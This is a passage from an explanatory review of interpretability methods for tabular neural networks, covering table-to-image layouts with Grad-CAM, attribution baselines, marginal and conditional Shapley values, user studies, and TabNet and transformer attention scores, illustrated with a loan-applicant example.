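Karolczak and Stefanowski examine the same difficulty for explanations based on prototypes, which are typical examples. Some image classifiers, such as ProtoPNet, explain a prediction by matching parts of the picture to prototypes. A network might classify a bird by comparing its beak with a beak it has learned. Candidate parts are easy to find in a picture, because any crop of a convolutional feature map can be used. They argue that researchers have not yet managed to do the same for tables, because columns have no spatial order and mix numbers with categories. Comparing whole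 rows doesn't help much either, since the distances between rows become nearly equal when there are many columns.

They propose to define a part of a table as a range of values in a few columns. Their example is "financial instability", meaning an income between 15,000 and 25,000 dollars and a debt above 5,000 dollars. Our nurse's debt is high enough, but she doesn't fit the definition because she earns more than 25,000 dollars.

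The ranges matter because a list of columns leaves out the values in them. When a saliency map highlights a cat's ears in a photograph, the viewer can still see the ears. But a highlight on income and debt could describe either a poor applicant with large debts or a rich one with none. Karolczak and Stefanowski make this criticism of TabCBM, an existing method that represents a concept as a weighted selection of columns without specifying values.

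Their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't offer a new algorithm or an experiment. They acknowledge that there are no standard tables with known concepts for testing such an algorithm, and suggest building artificial ones. An obvious objection is that decision trees and rule lists already describe applicants by ranges of values. They grant that early rule-learning research looked for concepts of this kind, but argue that large trees and long rule lists overwhelm readers. That is a fair complaint about a list of 300 rules, but a short list might serve a loan officer as well as a prototype would.

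### Redrawing the table as an image

Other researchers have tried to give the columns a neighbourhood. They assign each column a place in a picture, draw every row as a separate image, and train an image network on the results. The best-known method comes from Sharma, Vans and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInsight*. *Zero inflated high dimensional compositional data with DeepInsight* sets out the steps:

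1. Turn the table on its side, so that each column becomes a point described by its values for all the applicants.
2. Use a dimensionality-reduction algorithm such as t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together, to place these points on a plane.
3. Find the smallest rectangle that encloses them, rotate it upright, and convert the positions to pixels.

The bank does this once. It then makes a picture for each applicant by filling in the pixels with that applicant's values, so every picture has the same layout but different pixel brightnesses. The bank must first give job type a numerical code. If two columns land on the same pixel, DeepInsight averages their values (*LM-IGTD*, 2024).

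IGTD, from 2021, gives every column its own pixel. It ranks all pairs of columns by how different they are and all pairs of pixels by how far apart they are, then keeps swapping columns to make the two rankings agree as closely as possible. The rankings can't always match. On a two-by-two grid, each pixel has two neighbours and one pixel diagonally opposite. Suppose the columns least like age are income and debt. Only one of them can go in the corner opposite age, so the other ends up next to age, and a convolutional network will treat those two neighbouring columns as related.

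*Tab2Visual* (Mamdouh, El-Melegy and colleagues, 2025) turns each column into a coloured bar at a fixed position, and the bar's width shows the value. The user decides how many rows of bars to draw. The method has no step for finding similar columns.

*TabSOM* (Chushig-Muzo, Rodríguez de Cara and colleagues, 2026) starts with a self-organising map, a grid of typical applicants trained so that adjacent cells contain similar people. For each column, the algorithm finds the area of the grid where the typical applicants have high values and takes its centre as the column's preferred position. An assignment algorithm then gives every column its own cell while moving the columns as little as possible from these positions. Columns that are high for the same applicants therefore end up close together. If income were high exactly when debt was low, the two would be strongly related but far apart.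 TabSOM also draws lines between related columns, but only if the relationship is positive.

Dynomap, by Mostafa and colleagues, instead learns the layout while it learns to predict. Each column starts at a random position and appears in the picture as a blurred spot. Training adjusts the positions along with the network's weights to reduce the prediction error. Penalties stop the columns from collapsing onto one point, and the algorithm freezes the layout once the columns have almost stopped moving.

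### How much neighbourhood comes back

*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network* (2023) tested algorithms for reordering inputs on recordings of spoken words, where the correct order was known. A convolutional network reached 59.8% accuracy with the inputs in their natural order and 5.5% after a random shuffle. Rearranging the shuffled inputs with an adapted version of IGTD gave 5.7%, and the study's own algorithm gave 18%. Even though a good order existed, these algorithms recovered little of the lost accuracy.

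On small tables, layouts based on similarity have done badly. On the TabSOM benchmark's diabetes table, which has 768 patients and eight columns, DeepInsight with t-SNE scored an AUC of 0.59 and IGTD 0.55, while a simple bar-chart method scored 0.81 and TabSOM 0.82. An AUC of 0.5 means random guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking of patients. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues blame the instability of layouts such as t-SNE, and describe TabSOM's layout as fixed after a single run. But TabSOM's self-organising map also starts from randomly chosen rows, and a t-SNE layout is also fixed once computed.

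These results may reflect the training more than the layouts. In tests by Mamdouh and colleagues, logistic regression, a very simple model, scored 0.80 on a diabetes table of the same size, so a network that scores 0.55 has missed patterns that are easy to find. Some DeepInsight scores in the VG-TIE benchmark were below 0.5. Comparing TabSOM at 0.82 with the bar chart at 0.81 is more useful, because the bar chart scores almost the same without placing similar columns together.

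Mamdouh and colleagues used a table of satellite measurements to test how the arrangement of bars affects the network's scores. One or two rows worked best, and scores fell by about 10% with 16 rows. They conclude that compact arrangements better preserve the relationships between features. However, changing the number of rows also changes the shape of every bar, so the drop may not be due to the bars having new neighbours. The satellite table is also unusual because its columns are already pixels, containing brightness readings from a small patch of ground.

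The most careful comparison, *Understanding Gene Expression-to-Image Learning* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses much wider tables. It draws the activity of thousands of genes in single cells as images and trains the same network to recognise the cell type from each layout. It measures performance with an F1 score that counts rare and common cell types equally. On a table about diabetic kidney disease, DeepInsight with t-SNE scored 0.887 and a random layout 0.805. On Tabula Sapiens, a large atlas of human cells, the random layout scored higher, at 0.345 to 0.247. A fully connected network that used no images scored 0.931 on the kidney table, better than either layout, but did worse than the best image method on three of the other four tables.

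Lian and colleagues found a reason random layouts can compete. A t-SNE layout places similar genes so close together that many share a pixel, and averaging their values loses information. Enlarging the picture didn't help, because about half of the occupied pixels still contained more than one gene. Moving every gene to its own pixel improved the F1 score in all six of their main comparisons, even though it made the pictures less smooth. Placing similar genes near each other helped the network learn faster at the start of training, but keeping the genes separate mattered for the final result.

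### Reading a highlighted region

Once a table is redrawn as an image, Grad-CAM runs on it without modification and produces a heat map with convincing highlighted regions. A highlighted region in the redrawn table is a patch of grey pixels, so the viewer needs a key that lists which columns are there, whereas in a photograph the viewer can see that the region shows, for example, a snout.

*DeepFeature*, a 2021 extension of DeepInsight, automates this step. It collects the active regions for a whole class of samples and decodes them into a list of genes. The list can be long because one pixel can represent many genes. In one of the layouts that Lian and colleagues tested on Tabula Sapiens, an occupied pixel represented about 14 genes on average. *Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers* criticises DeepInsight for this overlap and proposes DeepMapper,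 which gives each column its own pixel so that each pixel's score applies to a single column.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid remains a problem even then. Lian and colleagues used ResNet-18, whose last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid. If 20,000 genes are spread evenly over the picture, each cell covers about 400 of them. A gene can then appear important just because an algorithm placed it near an important one. A highlighted region on a photograph is equally coarse, but the pixels inside it usually belong to the same object.

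VG-TIE scores each column by multiplying the heat at its position by the brightness of the picture there, which depends on how far the value is from the average. As with the black beetle, if our nurse's debt were exactly average, its spot would be black and its score zero, even if an average debt moved the network's prediction in the nurse's favor. VG-TIE also draws lines between columns, and a line that happens to cross a third column's position adds to that column's brightness.

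The bars of Tab2Visual are easier to trace to a column, because each one has its own rectangle. But a column with a value of zero has no bar, only white background. If an applicant has no debt, for instance, a heat map could correctly highlight that empty space, and a viewer might dismiss the highlight as an error.

Mostafa and colleagues largely avoid these problems in Dynomap by computing integrated gradients for the original columns instead of the picture. They then colour each column's position by its score. This also suits the network, whose final classifier receives the column values directly as well as the output of the convolutional layers. A Grad-CAM map of the picture would miss anything the classifier used from the values it receives directly.

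The Dynomap paper reports that columns with high scores cluster together in the learned layout, more than they do when the scores are shuffled among the positions. But some clustering would follow from the way Dynomap draws its pictures. Two columns drawn at nearly the same spot change the picture in nearly the same way, so the convolutional layers respond to them similarly. Shuffling the scores doesn't control for this effect, which makes the clusters harder to interpret.

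### What happens when the layout changes

If a heat map shows which columns matter to the prediction, it should highlight roughly the same columns after the researcher rearranges them and retrains the network. Lian and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. For the kidney table, they counted how many known marker genes, which biologists use to identify cell types, fell inside the highlighted region. The hit rate was 0.50 with the t-SNE layout and 0.25 with the random one. For podocytes, a type of kidney cell, the highlighted region contained all five listed markers with the t-SNE layout and two with the random one. The highlighted columns depended on the layout, although the networks' accuracy was similar, at 95.4% and 94.2%.

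Lian and colleagues see the higher hit rate as a sign that structured layouts are better for inspecting genes. They warn that the layout itself affects the shape of the highlighted regions, and that their result doesn't show that the genes cause the prediction. The hit rates could also differ for a simpler reason, even if both networks rely on the same five genes. Markers of one cell type tend to be active in the same cells, so t-SNE places them together and a single blob can cover all five. A random layout scatters them, so a coarse map would need five separate blobs.

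Alternatively, both heat maps might be faithful, because each layout needs its own trained network, and two networks can reach similar accuracy by using different genes. A deletion test on the original columns could help separate these explanations by showing whether each network loses accuracy without the genes its map highlights.

Other studies cover only parts of the question. Mamdouh and colleagues note that t-SNE gives different results between runs and is sensitive to its settings, so two analysts with the same table may start from different pictures. Mostafa and colleagues found that Dynomap's layout for the Parkinson's table was stable across repeated training runs, after correcting for rotations and shifts. This does not show that the scores would stay the same under a different layout. The scores changed when they used a different task or set of genes. For example, with a panel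 of 622 genes instead of 4,000, different genes scored highest for the same cancer types.

On the diabetes table, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues compared VG-TIE's Grad-CAM rankings with those of two tree-based models. All of them put glucose first, as any reasonable method should for diabetes, but they diverged below it. The number of pregnancies ranked high on one of the Grad-CAM measures and low for the trees. Since the trees and the image network are different models, the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong. The TabSOM paper leaves a comparison of Grad-CAM with SHAP, a standard attribution method for tables, to future work.

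Lian and colleagues also don't show how much the hit rates in their Grad-CAM comparison of gene layouts vary between networks trained on the same layout. They give one rate for each layout, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 0.50 and 0.25 comes from moving the genes and how much from training a new network.

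## Attributing a prediction to single columns

A feature attribution gives each column in an applicant's row one number, so it doesn't require an image or a meaningful column order. The numbers depend on which value the analyst substitutes for an absent column and how they divide credit among columns that carry much the same information.

### What stands in for an absent value

Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to an applicant's risk score for every year of age, and our nurse is 30. Integrated gradients then multiplies this slope by the distance between her age and the baseline. With a baseline of 0, her age gets an attribution of 0.02 × (30 − 0) = +0.6. With a baseline of 40, it gets 0.02 × (30 − 40) = −0.2. Both attributions are correct, but the first is relative to a newborn and the second to a 40-year-old. A loan officer who saw only the first would think her age had counted against her.

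Zero is still a common default baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses it unless otherwise specified because people typically consider it neutral. That is reasonable for images, where zero is a black pixel, but in a loan table the meaning of zero depends on the preprocessing. A row of zeros describes an applicant aged zero with no income if the columns are raw, and an applicant who is average in every column if the bank has standardised them.

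Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured how much the baseline matters by training networks on artificial tables with known effects. In one table, a column with a mean of 2 added its own value to the output. Its attributions should average 2 if the baseline is zero and 0 if the baseline is the column's mean, so the same column can look important or irrelevant. Koenen and Wright then built tables of 12 columns, repeated each setting 200 times, and correlated each column's attributions with its true effects. Integrated gradients did well on standardised columns. On unscaled columns with a zero baseline, it got worse as the effects became less linear, and using the column means as the baseline largely corrected this.

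In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five real tables. They replaced the highest-scoring columns with random noise and recorded how far the model's F1 score fell. Baselines that drew values uniformly from each column's range, or used the row furthest from the applicant, often did little better than a random one. Both can produce very unusual applicants. Baselines drawn from the training rows did well, as did a constant, but none was best everywhere. Haug and colleagues standardised the numerical columns, so a constant of zero would have been the average row. Their result therefore doesn't support using zero in raw columns.

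One of their six baselines came from image research, where it blurs a picture by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. To use it on tables, they had to put the columns in 1,000 random orders and average the results.

Categorical columns are harder because categories have no midpoint. If a bank codes four jobs as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero means whichever job came first, not "no job". Integrated gradients also requires a path from the baseline to the applicant. With one yes-or-no column per job, the halfway point between "clerk" and "nurse" is an applicant who is half of each, and the training data contained no such applicant. FT-Transformer has the same problem because a straight line between the learned vectors for two jobs passes through points that don't represent any job.

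A better approach is to substitute the jobs of real applicants and average the predictions. Suppose the model gives our nurse a 10% risk of default, and would give her 14% if she were a clerk and 30% if she were unemployed. If 20% of applicants are nurses, 60% are clerks and 20% are unemployed, the average is 16.4%, so her job gets a score of −6.4 percentage points. Compared only with clerks it would get −4, and compared only with the unemployed, −20. Every substituted job is now a real one, but the score depends on who applies to the bank. If a larger share of applicants were unemployed, the same model would produce a more negative score for the nurse's job.

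### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are columns and the payoff is the prediction. We start with no columns known, reveal them one at a time, and credit each column with the change in the prediction when that column is revealed. The change can depend on which columns are already known, so we average it over every possible order.

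Let v(S) be the prediction when only the columns in the set S are known, and M the number of columns. The Shapley value of column j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of columns in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in S come before j. Our four loan columns have 24 orders and 16 sets.

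Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four properties that single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the prediction with all columns known and the prediction with none.
- **Symmetry:** two columns that always make the same difference get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a column that never changes v gets zero.
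- **Linearity:** if a payoff is a weighted sum of several others, so are its Shapley values.

These properties leave no freedom in dividing the credit, but they don't determine v.

They also don't make the values show how columns work together. As with the snow and the pointed ears, an applicant with both a low income and a high debt might be compared with one who has neither. Each column then gets 0.5, whether the model refuses applicants who have either problem or only those who have both.

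The number of sets doubles with every extra column, so exact computation quickly becomes impractical. (Some networks avoid this step by outputting Shapley values themselves.) KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits a linear formula to predictions with some columns known and others absent, much as LIME does with superpixels. The difference is in how it weights each set:

π(S) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) )

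where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four columns, a set of one or three known columns has a weight of 0.25, and a pair has 0.125. KernelSHAP also forces the fitted formula to be exact when no columns are known and when all are. With every set included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, one of several equivalences that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, collect in their survey. In practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets. Haug and colleagues found that it did worse on their tables with 100 and 561 columns, where they couldn't increase the sample enough to keep up.

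### Marginal and conditional versions

To compute v(S), we need to fill in the unknown columns. The marginal version takes their values from other applicants at random, ignoring the columns we know:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version takes them only from applicants who match on the known columns:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The versions agree if the columns are independent of each other, but in most tables they aren't. For example, suppose a model takes two columns and outputs the first, f = x₁. Both columns have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and our applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 2.

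| Known columns | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The marginal version draws x₁ from all applicants, whose average x₁ is 0. The conditional version draws it from applicants with x₂ = 2, whose average x₁ is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

Shapley values average each column's contribution over the two possible orders. In the marginal version, x₁ adds 2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (2, 0). In the conditional version, x₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 1.2. Similarly, x₂ adds 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.8. The conditional values are therefore (1.2, 0.8), although the model never uses x₂.

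An unused column can get negative credit. If the applicant had x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, the conditional values would be 2.8 and −0.8.

### Which version to use

Supporters of the marginal version object that the conditional version can credit a column the model ignores, while supporters of the conditional version object that the marginal version creates impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a pension. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the second objection with a scatter plot of two correlated columns. Many of the points the marginal version needs lie far from any training data, so the model has to extrapolate, and a deep network can output almost anything there.

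Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI), which is closely related to waist circumference. The marginal version gave BMI no credit, while the conditional version gave it some and reduced the credit of the other columns. Chen and colleagues suggest that the conditional version could therefore reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive column that its developers removed, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could also find such substitutes.

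For their second case, a bank, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This nearly follows from the formula. In a linear model, the marginal value of a column is its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average, which is how much the score changes when the column moves to the average. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a deep network, or whether the applicants could make the changes.

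The conditional version did better in their third case. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one column from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because they gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped, which is what a biologist looking for genes to test would want. But when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which keeps more of the correlated columns, the model itself spread weight across those columns, and the marginal version could reflect this.

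*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar distinction and notes that marginal values can help with debugging by showing whether a model uses BMI or weight. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values and quotes the view that they reflect the information a column conveys rather than its algebraic role in the model.

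There is a stronger case for the marginal version if the scores should reflect what the model computes, since a score of 0.8 for a column the model doesn't use would mislead most loan officers. But for a deep network, the marginal scores depend partly on predictions for applicants who could never exist, so an auditor should check how unusual the substituted rows are. The conditional version avoids those rows if we can estimate it well, but its scores reflect relationships between columns in the table as well as the model.

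### Estimating conditional values with TabPFN

Conditional values are hard to estimate because few applicants, if any, match our nurse exactly on several columns. Olsen and Christensen use regression instead. The average prediction among matching applicants is also the guess with the lowest expected squared error when only the columns in S are known, so they train a second model to predict the original model's outputs from those columns.

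This needs a separate regression for nearly every set of columns. Training thousands of neural networks would take too long, but TabPFN can do each regression without further training. Olsen and Christensen use it only to estimate v, so they can explain any kind of model.

They first simulated eight correlated columns, for which they could compute the true Shapley values. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. Methods that assumed normally distributed data did better because the simulated data were normal, but they got notably worse when the distribution changed.

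Real tables have no known answer, so Olsen and Christensen measured how well the estimated v(S) predicted the model's output, averaged over all sets. On the continuous columns of Abalone, a table of shellfish measurements, the average correlation is 0.89. The error there was about 1.14 with TabPFN and 8.68 when they treated the columns as independent. This gap shows how much the correlations matter to the conditional version, but not that this version is right, because conditional estimates score better on this measure by design. With all the Abalone columns, TabPFN's error was 3.3% below that of the previous best method. It took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although it ran on a graphics processor and the older method did not.

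TabPFN did worse when the explained model was built from trees, whose predictions change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen call the loss marginal, which fits Adult, the census table, but not their table of wines. On Adult, the error was 0.029, against 0.026 for the best tree-based method. On the wines, the best version of TabPFN had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.071 for a random forest and 0.145 for treating the columns as independent. Exact computation was also slow on Adult, whose 14 columns form 16,384 sets. Explaining the predictions for 162 people took nearly three days with TabPFN's default settings.

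Olsen and Christensen also tested another way to handle absent values. TabPFN accepts missing entries, so a researcher could give it the full table once and mark the unknown columns as missing for each prediction. With the default version 2.5, this raised the error on the continuous Abalone columns from about 1.14 to 6.50, so a network that accepts a "missing" marker doesn't necessarily treat it as "no information". Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's artificial training tables rarely had whole columns missing.

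### From single rows to classes

A bank may also want to know which columns the model relies on for refused applicants as a group. Since a column means the same thing in every row, we can average its scores over many applicants. Averaging a pixel's scores wouldn't work for most photographs, because a pixel that shows a bee's antenna in one may show background in the next.

Grisci, Krause and Dorn (2021), in *Relevance aggregation for neural networks interpretability and knowledge discovery on tabular data*, developed a method for this. They start with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the units while keeping the total constant. They then combine the scores:

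1. Compute the relevance of every column in every row.
2. Drop the signs and divide by the largest score in the row, so that every row counts equally.
3. Average each column's scores over the rows of each class.
4. Average the class scores to get one global score per column, so that a large class doesn't outweigh a small one.

They tested it on an artificial table with 50 yes-or-no columns, two of which determined the target. The target was 1 if exactly one of the two was 1, a rule known as exclusive-or. Those two columns scored 0.92 and 0.90, and the next highest scored 0.06. Across ten training runs, the method always ranked the right two columns first, while decision trees found only 35% of them on average. Two standard statistical filters found almost none, because neither column alone helps predict the target.

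The scores still don't reveal the rule, because two columns with large separate effects could have the same scores.

Class-level scores can show differences that a global average hides. In a second artificial table with three classes, one column scored 0.52, 0.20 and 0.11 for the three classes, and another scored 0.14, 0.24 and 0.57. Grisci and colleagues also applied the method to a breast cancer table with 151 samples and 54,676 columns, which has too many scores to read row by row. A different classifier, a support vector machine, had an F1 of 0.956 with only the ten top-ranked columns and 0.905 with all of them. This shows that the selected columns contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, since other columns may carry the same information.

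Aggregation also loses detail. Once the signs are dropped, a high score doesn't show whether a column raised or lowered the predicted risk. Grisci and colleagues use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, because outliers affect it less. But an outlier may be the applicant we care about. If job type scores 1 for one refused applicant and 0.01 for nine others, the ordinary mean is 0.11 and the geometric mean 0.016, so a column that decided one case in ten scores close to zero. When a categorical variable is coded as several yes-or-no columns, Grisci and colleagues average those columns' scores instead of adding them, which can make a variable with many possible values look less important.

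### How often methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank the columns of the same row differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks, not all of them tabular. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The same study asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. About a third cited the theory behind a method, and 32% preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Another 23% chose LIME or SHAP because the data was tabular, and often gave no other reason. An auditor who chooses by intuition is unlikely to discover that a model works in an unexpected way.

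Koenen and Wright argue that most of the disagreement comes from baselines. In the age example, applicants aged 30, 40 and 50 score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 against a baseline of 0, and −0.2, 0 and 0.2 against a baseline of 40. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated across applicants, but the ranking of columns within one row can change. If our nurse's income scores 0.3, her age ranks above income with a baseline of 0 and below it with a baseline of 40. On COMPAS, Koenen and Wright found that most methods agreed well when each column was compared across people, even though the rankings within rows differed.

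Their simulations used independent columns with additive effects, so they couldn't detect two other sources of disagreement: correlation, which separates marginal from conditional values, and interaction. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examines when the two methods agree on tabular data if they share a baseline. They disagree, for example, on f = x₁ × x₂² when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. Shapley values give each column 1/2, because the output is 0 until both are present. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second, because the squared column has a steeper gradient along the path.

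Some disagreement between the methods is useful because they measure different things. If the predicted risk stops rising at a debt of 10,000 dollars, our nurse's debt of 12,000 gets a positive score from integrated gradients and zero from the plain gradient. The zero correctly indicates that paying off 1,000 dollars won't lower her predicted risk.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this point. For sufficiently flexible models, methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near an input. In its tests on five tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than SHAP and integrated gradients, probably because the tasks involved local changes. Koenen and Wright found that the gradient was a poor measure of how much a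 column contributed to a particular prediction, but very good at separating columns that mattered from columns that didn't.

An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the baseline and the definition of v along with the scores.

### Whether attributions help people predict a model

If an attribution helps people understand a model, it should help them predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 trained undergraduates, using movie reviews and the Adult table. On Adult, a neural network predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year.

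Hase and Bansal used two tests. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new people. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The new people were always shown without explanations, because LIME's output would have revealed the network's prediction. In the counterfactual test, students saw a person and the network's prediction, then predicted its output after a change to that person's data. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases between right and wrong predictions, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the person's true income.

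Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the network's output about 71% of the time on the Adult dataset. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.25 percentage points (p = 0.014). The other four methods raised it by between 0.3 and 5.3 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. On movie reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point.

The tabular result is encouraging, but it was the only significant one among ten combinations of method and data. If no method worked, ten independent tests would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result below p = 0.05. Another reason for doubt is that the composite method, which showed students LIME's scores together with three other explanations, raised accuracy on Adult by just 0.3 points. Perhaps the extra material distracted them, or LIME's gain was partly luck. Students' ratings of the explanations also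 didn't predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found a similar gap between how well people thought they understood explanations and how well they actually understood them. It tested people's comprehension of LIME and SHAP explanations for one case far from the boundary between the model's classes and one close to it. Comprehension scores for SHAP were significantly lower on the close case, while those for LIME didn't differ significantly. Near the boundary, positive and negative contributions almost cancel, which may make the chart harder to interpret. Of 20 participants who gave feedback, 15 said the far case was harder, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the close case correctly.

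People may also want an attribution for purposes other than prediction. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) is a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law. Participants called SHAP plots "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought the plots might mislead. Yet some thought a plot could help a customer contest a decision by showing where to inquire further. The study didn't test whether customers could do this.

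*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked a judge, apparently not a human participant, to predict how a tree model's output would change when its three most influential columns were altered. With SHAP values, the judge was right 53.3% of the time. Adding a written explanation raised this to 57.9%, which wasn't a significant difference. The study compares these figures with a chance rate of 33.3% for three possible answers, but always answering "higher" would have scored 47%, because the output rose in 28 of the 60 cases. Every condition included the SHAP values, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

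## Attention weights as a measure of a column's importance

KernelSHAP and integrated gradients need many extra runs of the model for every applicant. A network with attention computes its attention weights while predicting our nurse's probability of default, so importance scores taken from those weights need little extra computation. But a transformer produces a grid of weights for every head in every layer, and the bank wants one number per column. Several methods turn the grids into column scores, and they can rank the columns of the same row differently.

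### TabNet's masks

TabNet needs the least conversion because its weights belong to columns from the start. In the design that Arık and Pfister (2021) set out in *TabNet*, step i computes a mask M[i] with one weight between 0 and 1 for each column, and multiplies every column by its weight before processing it. The weights in a mask add up to 1:

M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h_i(a[i−1]))

Here a[i−1] is information from the previous step, and h_i is a small learned layer that turns it into one score per column. Like softmax, sparsemax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, but it gives low-scoring columns a weight of exactly zero. If income, debt, age and job type score 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, softmax gives them weights of 0.42, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.13, while sparsemax gives them 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0.

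The factor P[i−1] lowers the scores of columns that earlier steps have used. For each column, it is the product of (γ − M[j]) over the earlier steps j, where γ is a setting of 1 or more. With γ = 1, a column that took the full weight at one step has its score multiplied by zero at every later step. Larger values of γ allow more reuse.

Some steps contribute more to the prediction than others. Each one outputs a vector d[i], and the network sets the negative entries to zero and adds up the vectors over all steps. Arık and Pfister therefore weight each mask by η[i], the sum of the entries of d[i] after the negative ones become zero:

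importance of column j = Σ_i η[i] M_j[i] / Σ_k Σ_i η[i] M_k[i]

Suppose the nurse's first mask gives 0.7 to income and 0.3 to debt, with η = 3, and her second gives 0.5 each to debt and age, with η = 1. Income then totals 2.1, debt 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and age 0.5. Dividing by the overall total of 4 gives importances of 0.525, 0.35 and 0.125, with zero for job type. Averaging these over all applicants gives a global ranking.

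The formula is only an approximation. Arık and Pfister point out that a mask weight would equal a column's importance if the rest of the step were linear, which it isn't. The factor η[i] also doesn't account for the network's last layer, which multiplies the entries of the summed vector by different weights, so a step could have a large η and little effect on the prediction. A column with a weight of zero at every step could still affect the prediction, because the network computes its first mask from all the columns.

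In tests on artificial tables, TabNet's masks mostly picked out the relevant columns. In one table the target depends on columns 3 to 6, and the masks gave almost no weight to any others. In a harder one, column 11 determines whether the target depends on columns 1 and 2 or on columns 3 to 6, and the masks gave weight to column 11 as well as to the relevant group. But Arık and Pfister trained the networks that produced these masks on 10 million rows, because the masks were sharper than with the 10,000 rows they used to compare accuracy. A bank with 20,000 past applicants has a dataset much closer in size to the 10,000 rows.

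They also ranked 12 columns of Adult, the census table, and compared the result with published rankings from other methods. TabNet's ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the SHAP ranking and 0.71 with the built-in importance scores of XGBoost, a library for boosted trees. The SHAP and XGBoost rankings correlate less with each other, at 0.48. However, TabNet ranks marital status ninth, while SHAP ranks it second.

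### Rows, columns and diagonals of an attention map

FT-Transformer makes its prediction from the [CLS] token, so Gorishniy and colleagues used only the weights with which that token draws on the columns. For applicant i, let p_ihl be the [CLS] row of the map from head h in layer l. With H heads in each of L layers and n applicants, they compute

p_i = (1 / (H × L)) Σ_h Σ_l p_ihl and p = (1 / n) Σ_i p_i

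Here p_i is the applicant's own set of scores, and p is the global set. The procedure takes one run of the network per applicant, while permutation importance takes one run for each column plus one more.

TabTransformer has no [CLS] token. It passes all its categorical tokens, together with the numerical columns, to a final network. For TabTransformer and SAINT, Borisov and colleagues tried two other measures of importance. One sums each column of the attention map, which gives the total weight a token receives from all the tokens. The other uses the diagonal, which contains the weight each token gives itself.

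An invented map for the nurse shows how much the choice can matter. Each row lists the weights with which one token draws on the others:

| Token | Age | Income | Job type | Debt | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Income | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Job type | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Debt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
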